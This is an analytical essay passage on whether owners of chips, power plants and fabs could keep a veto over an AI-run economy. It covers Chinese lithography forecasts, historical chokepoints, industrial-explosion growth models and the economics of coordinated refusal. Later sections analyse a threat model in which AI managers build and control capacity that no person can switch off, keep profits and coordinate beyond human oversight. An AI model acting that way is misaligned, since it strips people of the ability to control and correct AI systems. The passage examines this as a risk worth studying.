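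Chinese companies began by stockpiling machines that print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the generation before EUV. They imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, can make chips of the 7 nm generation if a fab prints a layer several times. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's widely publicized 7 nm chips to immersion machines that Chinese fabs bought from ASML before the restrictions.

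China has come furthest with finished AI accelerators. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of the Chinese market, Huawei had 28 percent, and four smaller Chinese suppliers together had 19 percent, according to market research cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of at most about 270,000, so it replaced no more than about half of the chips that Nvidia stopped delivering. These counts also don't measure how powerful each chip is. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, notes that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training models, partly because of its software.

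Memory is a harder problem. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei ships its own, but nobody has identified the source. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) reports that some in the industry expect Chinese companies to struggle to mass-produce even two older generations of this memory within two to three years.

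Chinese-made tools made up about 25 percent of the equipment installed in China's fabs in 2024 and about 35 percent in 2025, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). YMTC, which makes storage chips, once bought about half its equipment from American companies and is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The Chinese tools are mainly for etching, cleaning and adding layers. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) identifies the remaining gaps as lithography, the best measuring equipment and the most advanced chips.

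Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making immersion DUV machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the plan is for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. China imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, so even the 2027 target is less than half of what it was importing annually. The Chinese machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's.

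China has a prototype EUV lithography machine that fills most of a factory floor. It produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025. Engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines, according to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the Reuters report. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

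AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines could enter large-scale commercial use. One method counts from the start of the industry's effort. Companies began commercial work on EUV in 1997, and TSMC used it for 5 nm production 23 years later, in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in 2015 and stepped up its work around 2021, so the same 23 years would bring it to commercial use between 2038 and 2044. The other method compares machines. China's 2025 prototype resembles the demonstration tools ASML had between 2006 and 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from commercial 5 nm production, so this method gives 2037 to 2039. The same two methods give 2032 to 2038 for Chinese immersion DUV machines good enough to make 7 nm chips.

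Analysts at the bank UBS, cited by TrendForce, also think China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, but they expect high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a factory can make many DUV machines before any of them prints 7 nm chips reliably. China's 2028 target likewise refers to a first working chip, and ASML took more than a decade to go from its first demonstration tools to commercial use.

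A forecast based on one company's history could easily be wrong by several years. China knows which approaches failed for ASML, employs some of ASML's former engineers and can take apart the ASML machines it owns. But ASML could rely on the world's best makers of lenses and lasers. Chinese companies have barely started on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs, and they make less than 1 percent of the coatings that China uses for DUV.

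The United States and its allies have not used all their leverage either. China makes its advanced chips on ASML machines, and the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing those machines for China's leading chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware. The bill had not become law by late 2026. If it does, Chinese fabs could start losing existing capacity years before Chinese machines can replace it.

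### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Clayton and colleagues argue that coercion drives its targets to build alternatives, and their main example is Russia's payment system. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks. Russia responded by building a domestic system for processing card payments. When both companies left Russia in 2022, Russians could still pay with their cards inside the country.

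The example supports the theory, but other things also softened the sanctions of 2022. Western governments let Russia keep collecting money for most of its oil and gas that year. And the new payment system could not stop those governments from freezing about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves.

The chip controls are stronger evidence. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE, had a prototype DUV machine in 2011 but sold almost none, because Chinese fabs could buy much better ones from ASML. A toolmaker improves its machines by watching them fail in a working fab, so without customers SMEE could not catch up. Export controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to use Chinese tools even though they were worse. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the controls by spending more on research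 at home.

China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated a change already under way. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. But the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, and the shift may be less final than these observers claim, because Chinese companies still bought 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in six months when Huawei was offering an alternative.

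An owner can also drive customers away by overcharging them. In 1922 Britain restricted rubber exports from its Asian colonies, which grew about 70 percent of the world's supply, to raise the price. Planters in the Dutch East Indies expanded, American companies recycled more tires, and by the time Britain ended the restrictions in 1928, its colonies' share had fallen to little more than half. Chile's export tax similarly made synthetic nitrogen more attractive, though Chile collected the tax for over 30 years before it lost the market.

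In other cases, buyers became dependent again once the pressure eased. The United States imported about 35 percent of its oil in 1973 and cut that share to 27 percent by 1985. Then oil became cheap, and by 2005 the share had risen to 60 percent. In 2017, Saudi Arabia closed the border through which Qatar exported its helium, and Qatar had to shut its helium plants for several weeks. Taiwan still let its reliance on Qatar nearly double between 2021 and 2025.

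Rare earths are the clearest exception to the claim that using a chokepoint destroys it. China lost part of its share of mining after 2010 but kept about 90 percent of refining. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell by about three-quarters within two months, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. The United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software in July, and in November it suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China probably won more with rare earths in 2025 than in 2010.

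So a substitute weakens an owner permanently only if someone keeps paying for it after the original supply becomes cheap again, as Japan did for Lynas but nobody did for Molycorp. The US government seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In July 2025 it bought a stake in the company that now runs Mountain Pass and guaranteed a minimum price for its output for ten years.

An owner can therefore keep its leverage by ending a cutoff before the substitutes are finished. China's two-month extension on gallium may work like this, whatever the ministry intended. American buyers can get the metal for now, so they have less reason to pay extra for Australian gallium, but they can't be sure of getting any in February. Russia, by contrast, withheld most of its pipeline gas from Europe long enough for its customers to finish replacing it.

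### Built by people, mostly with public money

These cases probably make chokepoints look weaker than they are. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats never have to be carried out because the targets give in. When that happens, there is no cutoff for historians to time.

Governments also made nearly all the decisions to withhold supplies, and they can force their companies to give up sales. A private owner of data centers would have to bear those losses itself. The targets were single countries or groups of countries, never the whole world economy, and they could usually trade with someone else. Even Germany in 1914 had coal, chemists and neutral neighbors.

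Governments paid for most of the fast replacements too. They financed the American rubber factories and helped pay for Lynas, and China's third national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest. An AI operator that wanted to replace the owners' assets would need money on that scale, from its own income or from a government that supported it.

The durations in the table also reflect how fast people could learn and build. In a 2021 survey, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled people as China's most important shortage in making chip equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. People involved in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them, and they earned bonuses for putting them back together.

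## How fast could AI systems build replacements?

AI systems and robots might learn and build much faster than people have. If they could build power plants, data centers and chip factories without buying anything from the present owners, the owners' refusal to supply an AI-run economy would matter only until the replacements were running.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, makes the main argument that AI systems could build replacements quickly. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and output keeps doubling because nobody has to wait for a new generation of workers. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to happen in stages.

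| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labor | People, on instructions from AI systems | Ten times today's output within a few years |
| Autonomous factories | Robots and other machines | A doubling about once a year at first |
| Molecular manufacturing | Machines the size of large molecules | A doubling every few days or weeks |

With AI-directed labor, an AI system might watch an inexperienced electrician through a camera and explain each step, so a builder could hire almost anyone. Until the factories became autonomous, however, the builder would still need human workers, and they could strike.

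The yearly figure assumes existing physical technology, with AI systems doing all the thinking and robots all the manual work. Hadshar and Davidson call their estimate for molecular machines very uncertain. It rests partly on experience curves, which show that the cost of many products falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels, the fall has been around 20 percent. If a robot economy took a year to double and each later doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, 6.6 doublings would take under four years instead of 6.6 years. But the curve depends on how much of a product the whole world has ever made, so a newcomer with 1 percent of existing capacity would learn little from its first few doublings, except in new products such as robots.

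The other basis is biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that complex physical things can copy themselves quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this weak evidence about machines, because nobody knows whether the comparison holds. Fruit flies also rely on food that other organisms have already made.

### An economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the yearly figure with much better data. Binder used input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, need electricity, ore and machining, and power plants in turn need metal. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder then applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest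 rate at which such a system can grow. By this method, a fully automated economy using 2017 methods of production would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it has no spare workers to staff extra factories, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Robots could remove that limit cheaply. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work, which takes about six weeks if it runs day and night.

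Binder finds that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth could also be faster than the main estimate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical series, Binder assumes that builders can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from any period since 1947, and the central estimate becomes a doubling every four to eight months.

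No economy would start at these speeds, because they apply to one that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. The real economy has few machine tools to spare, and Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The current owners would probably gain leverage in those first years. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive before they became cheap. The first replacement power plants would need steel, turbines and electricity from existing companies.

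Input-output tables also don't show chokepoints, because they record how much each industry buys but not whether a supplier could refuse to sell. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change Binder's growth rate, but losing the chips altogether would leave that economy without workers. The tables divide the whole economy into only 402 industries, too few to show a single product such as an EUV machine. Binder's calculation estimates how fast an economy could copy equipment it already knows how to make, not how long a builder would take to stop depending on ASML.

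### Concrete, ore and permits

Some steps don't go much faster with more robots. Engineers usually judge the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it, and a new chip line takes months to adjust. Such delays matter most when everything else is fast. If new capacity takes T years to start working, the economy's growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

where r is the growth rate it would have with no delay. The last factor appears because the capacity that starts up today depends on what the economy could afford T years ago, when it was smaller. With a delay of one year, the equation gives these results:

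| Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 19 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 5 months |

A forecast of weekly doubling therefore depends on cutting construction times to days. That may be possible for some equipment. According to Epoch AI, Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that plentiful robot labor could double within weeks. Epoch could think of no other public study that worked through a specific technology in this way. A chip factory would be much harder to simplify than a solar power system.

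Ore scarcity seems a weaker objection. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so its costs could rise a lot without slowing growth much. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replied that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy's entire output, but accepted that manufacturers would use less as prices rose. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

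These shortages would come too late to preserve the current owners' leverage. Building a tenth of the world's industrial capacity would take only about a tenth of the materials, which existing mines could supply. But the mines' owners might refuse to sell, and robots cannot make new ore deposits.

Getting permits could take longer than getting ore. If independent capacity could double every year, a two-year review would take as long as two doublings. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. Binder also thinks no single state or country could stop the process, because the factories would move to a neighbor that allowed them. Developers of gas-powered data centers already do this. But the factories couldn't escape restrictions by moving if all the governments with suitable sites answered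 to the same threatened owners.

A forum post sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder about this work commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because Binder's model leaves out wars, failed projects and owners who refuse to sell.

### How close are the robots?

Robots in 2026 were a long way from running this kind of economy. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do much useful work. Robotic arms do a lot of factory work, and manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, but at the recent pace their production takes about eight years to double.

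AI software is improving robots' skills. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. If the software became good enough for most manual work, factories would be the next limit. Denain and Rivière think that Chinese companies could build a robot factory in six to nine months if money were no object, while most Western countries would need more than two years. A Western company could save time by converting a car plant. Ford switched its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

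The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six. If nobody else bought any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Reducers need less precision than chips and no clean rooms, so companies could expand production fairly easily. However, much of the supply chain is in China, so an American builder might still depend on Chinese suppliers even if it no longer needed its local power company.

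Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots factories could make if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as 42 million people working 40 hours a week, more than three times the workforce of US manufacturing. The estimate assumes that people still run the factories and leaves out robots that help build robots, so it may be too low for the later years. It still suggests a wait of about three years between capable robot software and a robot workforce large enough to matter.

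### From 1 percent to a tenth

The time an independent builder needs depends on how much capacity it starts with and how fast that capacity doubles. Suppose that existing owners hold 100 units of capacity and do not expand, while independent capacity starts at 1 unit. After n doublings, the independent share of the total is

2^n / (100 + 2^n)

It reaches a tenth when independent capacity is 11.1 units, after 3.5 doublings, and half when it is 100 units, after 6.6.

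| Independent capacity doubles every | Existing owners' capacity doubles every | A tenth of the total after | Half of the total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | (no growth) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | (no growth) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| year | (no growth) | 3.5 years | 6.6 years |
| year | 2 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| year | year | never | never |

A newcomer's share of computing capacity depends on the existing owners' growth as well as its own. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, a newcomer that started with 1 percent of the total and doubled its capacity every year would have 0.6 percent after the first year. To reach 10 percent in three years, it would have to grow more than sevenfold each year.

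The owners probably can't keep growing that fast. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and thinks growth at recent rates would soon require a transformation of the economy. Owners who refused to supply the economy would also lose the sales that pay for their expansion. It is therefore reasonable to assume no growth after a cutoff, though not in the years before one.

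The existing owners would lose most of their leverage once a newcomer had even a modest share of capacity. With an elasticity of 2, the controlled-share formula implies that their full withdrawal would multiply costs by 101 at the start, by 10 once the newcomer had a tenth of capacity, and by 2 once it had half. For someone trying to escape a veto, the date when independent capacity reaches a tenth therefore matters more than the date when it reaches half.

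An entire economy cannot switch to a tenth of its former capacity as easily as one country can switch suppliers. How long the owners keep their veto depends on how much capacity the essential work needs. If food, water, hospitals and the construction of more capacity together need 10 percent of the total, the veto ends after 3.5 doublings. If they need half, it lasts for 6.6 doublings, and the owners could cause enormous damage in the meantime. A cutoff that began when the newcomer already had a tenth of the capacity would at least have a foreseeable end, because at one doubling a year the newcomer would match the owners in about three more years.

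The newcomer also has to obtain its first unit. If it starts with 0.1 units instead of 1, it needs another 3.3 doublings to reach the same size. The present owners make nearly all the machines it would start with, so their best opportunity to refuse to supply it is at the beginning.

### Which layer takes longest to copy?

The doubling arithmetic applies to a complete supply chain. A builder with enough power for 40 units of computing, buildings for 25 and chips for 2 can run only 2 units. If the layers cannot substitute for one another, the layer that takes longest to copy determines how long a veto lasts.

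Power is unlikely to be the slowest part to replace. Binder's four-year figure is for doubling all US electricity generation, and a builder trying to keep essential services running would need far less. It could combine gas engines, turbines, solar panels and batteries from many manufacturers. Data center buildings take only a year or two to complete, and they consist mostly of equipment that many companies know how to make.

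Chips take longer. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate how many AI accelerators the industry can produce from expected deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, because memory currently limits production. Three companies already know how to make this memory and can ease the shortage by adding production lines, just as TSMC can add fabs in four or five years. But nobody outside ASML has made a commercial EUV machine, so a builder that ASML refused to supply would have to learn how to make its first one before it could start doubling the number it had.

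Much of what ASML's engineers know is also unwritten. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. An EUV machine is far more complicated than that laser, and its makers have published much less about it. An AI system that had read every patent and paper on EUV machines would still have to rediscover many details by testing real parts.

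AI could speed up such work, but only the parts that don't depend on physical tests. ASML and its suppliers needed about two decades. Suppose AI systems did the design and analysis ten times faster while the tests took as long as before. If tests took up a quarter of the original time, the project would take 6.5 years. If they took up half, it would take 11. Builders could shorten the testing by trying many designs at once, though each test would need expensive prototypes. A fab would then need about another year to install the machines and adjust its lines.

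ASML's know-how may also become easier to copy. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would do most of ASML's engineering, so some of what experienced engineers now know by feel would be stored in sensor records and AI models. A rival who obtained those files might save years.

Lithography would therefore probably be the slowest part to replace for anyone who needs the most advanced chips. Replacing it would take roughly five to ten years even with much faster engineering, and longer without it. Replacing the present owners' other assets would add little to this delay, because a builder could do that at the same time.

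An economy that could manage with older chips could make them with immersion DUV machines, which Nikon in Japan makes as well as ASML, instead of waiting for EUV. Using worse chips is a serious disadvantage, as China's experience shows. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But essential services might need only a small part of that capacity. The slowest layer to replace would then be the fabs themselves, which would take four or five years to build, or somewhat less with robot builders.

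### Needing less

Operators can also weaken an owner's leverage by needing less of what the owner supplies. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75 percent of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

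That rate exaggerates how quickly operators can do without chips. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Lower profit margins reduce prices without reducing the number of chips needed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls only 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices across the market fall by only about half each year.

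| Yearly fall in the computing needed for fixed work | Time until 1 unit does the work that now takes 100 |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |

The threefold rate is the best guide here because it leaves out cheaper chips and lower profit margins. At that rate, a newcomer with 1 percent of today's computing capacity could take over today's workload in about four years without adding chips. Better algorithms also give an operator time to build a fab after existing fabs stop delivering. With a five-year chip life and fast growth before the cutoff, about half the chips would still be working four years later. If algorithms had kept improving threefold a year, those chips could do about 40 times today's work. The last of them would fail in the fifth year, so the operator would still need a replacement fab by then.

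Better algorithms reduce the computing capacity needed for a fixed amount of essential work, which weakens the threat to shut that work down. They don't raise a newcomer's share of the world's computing capacity, because everyone can use them.

Total demand for computing power can still rise. Suppose a company uses $1 of computing to check each of a million invoices. If each check later needs only 10 cents of computing, and the company then finds it worthwhile to check 20 million documents, it will need twice as much computing as before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

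Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold on comparable assumptions. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each on average. Zhu finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at length, which uses more tokens per answer.

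Hardware is also getting better at running AI agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI said that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Chip and data center owners can lose their veto over basic services while gaining leverage over customers who want to do more. A water utility that only has to keep its water clean can run last year's model on old chips. An AI company or an army that has to stay ahead of a rival needs as much computing power as the rival has, however efficient both become.

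### Who would own the replacements?

A new power plant ends the leverage of the old plant's owner, but whoever controls the new plant may gain as much. When Amazon builds a gas plant in Texas, leverage moves from a utility to Amazon. If Terafab succeeds, some of TSMC's leverage will move to Elon Musk. In both cases people still hold the leverage, though often fewer people than before.

The present owners will probably build many of the replacements. The five hyperscalers have the money, sites and chips that a self-copying industry would need to start. They could use robots to replace the power companies and perhaps some chip suppliers, while keeping control of the data centers.

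States may gain even more. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, as Binder notes. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its output every year while everyone else stood still, it would have half after two years and 90 percent after a little over five. They also discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build advanced AI but still expand their industry fastest, since they may find it easier to clear land and override objections.

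Humans as a whole lose leverage only if no person controls the new assets. AI systems generally can't own property, but companies can, and a company's human directors may have no practical way to stop or redirect what its AI managers build. A useful test of control is whether any person could switch the new plants off, or decide whom they supply, without the AI's cooperation.

Suppose people own 100 units of capacity and robots add 50. If other people control all 50 new units, the original owners' share falls to two-thirds, but people together still control all the capacity. If no person controls 30 of the new units, people together can withhold 120 of the 150 units, or 80 percent. With an elasticity of 2, withholding all 120 would multiply costs by 5, whereas the economy would stop if people controlled all the capacity and withheld it.

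If uncontrolled capacity kept doubling every year and human-controlled capacity did not grow, people's combined share of the total would fall from 99 percent to 90 percent in three and a half years. They would lose much of their leverage while still owning nearly everything. This could take longer if AI-controlled industry could not make an essential part of its supply chain itself. If it still bought its EUV machines from ASML, for example, it would depend on whoever controlled ASML, however many power plants and robots it had.

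The present owners can also set conditions before a replacement industry starts, because its first machines, chips and sites have to come from them. In exchange for supplying these, they could insist on a shutdown switch or a share of the votes. A buyer would accept far fewer conditions once it could make its own machines and chips.

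## Could the owners really refuse, and would they?

Owners can insist on conditions like these only if their threat to refuse is believable, and refusing could do them far more harm than lost sales. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would schedule food deliveries, process payments and operate air defenses. Owners who cut off enough electricity to stop that economy would lose those services along with everyone else.

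An owner could prepare by storing food, keeping a private generator, or exempting hospitals and food suppliers from the shutdown. But every exemption makes it easier for the other side to hold out.

Investors who own shares in many companies have another reason not to refuse. BlackRock, ASML's largest shareholder, also manages large holdings in Nvidia and Microsoft for its clients. If ASML stopped selling machines, those clients could lose money on all three.

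### Let the other owner do it

Even owners who want the same concession would each prefer that another owner refuse service to get it. Suppose two companies, A and B, each own half of a country's data centers, and both want AI developers to accept human inspectors. Each refusal makes inspections stricter, which is worth 6 to each company. A company that refuses loses 8 through lost income and disruption. A company that stays open while the other refuses also gains customers worth 3. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

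| | B refuses | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | −2, 9 |
| A stays open | 9, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by staying open whatever B does. It gets 9 instead of 4 if B refuses, and 0 instead of −2 if B stays open. The same is true for B, so neither refuses and both get nothing, although each would have gained 4 if they had refused together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

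A contract that fined either company more than 5 for staying open would make refusal the better choice for both. But an American court might not enforce a boycott agreement. If a government instead ordered both companies to stop, the government would hold the veto.

Higher stakes can also solve the problem. If each refusal brought concessions worth 12 instead of 6, A would get 16 by joining B's refusal and only 15 by staying open. It would also gain 4 by refusing alone. So owners who would never act together over ordinary terms might do so in an emergency. But a slow loss of control may never produce an emergency, because each small step hurts the owners less than refusing would.

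The problem changes when either owner could stop the economy alone, as the only makers of two different essential machines could. Suppose one refusal wins the full 12 for both and a second adds nothing. The owner who refuses gets 4 and the other gets 12, so each waits for the other to refuse. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If neither knows what the other will do, in equilibrium each refuses with a probability of one in three, and 44 percent of the time nobody does. Adding more such owners can make it less likely that anyone refuses. With ten, the chance that nobody does rises to 64 percent.

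### Owning the capital and losing control anyway

So far, the owners have been able to refuse. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that they might lose that ability. In Millidge's account, people could own all the capital when AI takes over the work, live in peace, and still lose control of the economy.

Millidge compares the owners of power plants, data centers and chip factories to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's productive wealth and dominated its politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been well placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

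Millidge thinks one reason is that industry created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which earned far more than land. The landowners could in theory have kept up by buying a share of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. Even today, no investor can buy a piece of every startup in Silicon Valley.

Owners also struggle to charge for uses of their property that they don't understand. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent, but he had no idea what a factory on that field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. If AI agents understood a new business better than their investors did, they could likewise keep some of the profit and reinvest it. The original owners' share of the economy would then shrink as the economy grew.

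Shareholders also know less about their companies than managers do, and those who invest in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would work faster than their human overseers and might coordinate better with one another. Millidge therefore expects people to lose practical control well before they lose majority ownership of capital.

The last argument, that AI systems could become the only ones who understand how a plant works, is the most serious for the owners of power plants and fabs because it doesn't depend on AI systems owning property. They can keep profits for themselves only if they can hold money, and the law generally doesn't let them own property.

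Millidge doesn't expect poverty to follow. People could live far better than today while their share of the economy shrank, and they might keep political power longer than economic power. So that people keep both, Millidge would stop anyone from creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

### A leak of 1 percent

In Millidge's simple illustration of dilution, if 1 percent of the value goes to newcomers in every "round" of investment, the original owners have 0.99^n of the total after n rounds. That is half after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. Millidge thinks newcomers probably get more than half in each round, which would leave the original owners with less than a tenth after four rounds.

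A round has no fixed length, so it is more useful to measure dilution against growth. Suppose everyone reinvests all their returns, but a fraction *l* of the original owners' returns leaks to newcomers. If the whole economy's capital grows at a rate *g*, the original owners' capital grows at (1 − *l*)*g*. By the time the economy is G times its starting size, the original owners' share is

G^(−*l*)

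The share therefore halves after 1/*l* doublings of the economy.

| Returns that leak | Doublings until newcomers hold a tenth | Doublings until newcomers hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 2 |

A hundred doublings would make the economy about 10^30 times its present size, which is physically impossible, so a 1 percent leak is harmless to the owners for any period worth planning for. But with a 50 percent leak and an economy that doubles every year, newcomers would hold a tenth within four months and half after two years.

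If the owners spend 10 percent of their returns on houses and holidays while the newcomers reinvest everything, the owners fall behind as fast as if that 10 percent had leaked. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the leak, which the history of the aristocracy can help us estimate.

### What happened to Britain's landowners?

*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) tracks the wealth of Britain's hereditary peers using probate records, which give the official value of a person's estate at death. The peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Their average wealth then fell from over £20 million in modern money to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*.

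The British economy roughly tripled between 1858 and 1914. If half of the peers' returns had gone to newcomers, the peers' share should have fallen by about two-fifths. The records show no clear fall, which suggests that newcomers received a much smaller part of the returns than Millidge supposes.

Part of the explanation is that the aristocracy absorbed its rivals. Nearly half of the new peerages between 1880 and 1945 went to businessmen, according to *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier study of the same records, finds that these newcomers' much greater wealth hid a decline among the older families between the wars. It dates the serious decline to the Second World War. Established landowners were also highly adaptable between 1870 and 1935, according to Rothery's study of landed families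 below the rank of peer in three English counties.

When the aristocracy declined, industrialists were losing their share of the nation's wealth too. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of it around 1900 and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 percent in 1920 and reached 80 percent by 1950. The peers' losses were probably smaller than recorded, because families avoided the tax with gifts and trusts that don't appear in probate. Even so, the aristocracy seems to have lost more to the state than to newcomers with better investments.

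Landowners also kept high office for a long time. Up to a third of cabinet members in the Conservative governments of the 1950s and 1960s were aristocrats, according to City AM's *Forget the Old Etonian chumocracy*. A 1999 act removed 667 hereditary peers from the House of Lords and let 92 stay (*House of Lords Act 1999*). The last hereditary peers lost their seats in April 2026 (Macartney, 2026, *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*).

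But they had lost their veto long before. Until 1911, the House of Lords could block any law. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The government fought two elections over the issue and threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would vote its way. In 1911 the Lords gave in and accepted a law that ended their veto over budgets and let them delay but not block most other laws. They remained rich for decades afterward.

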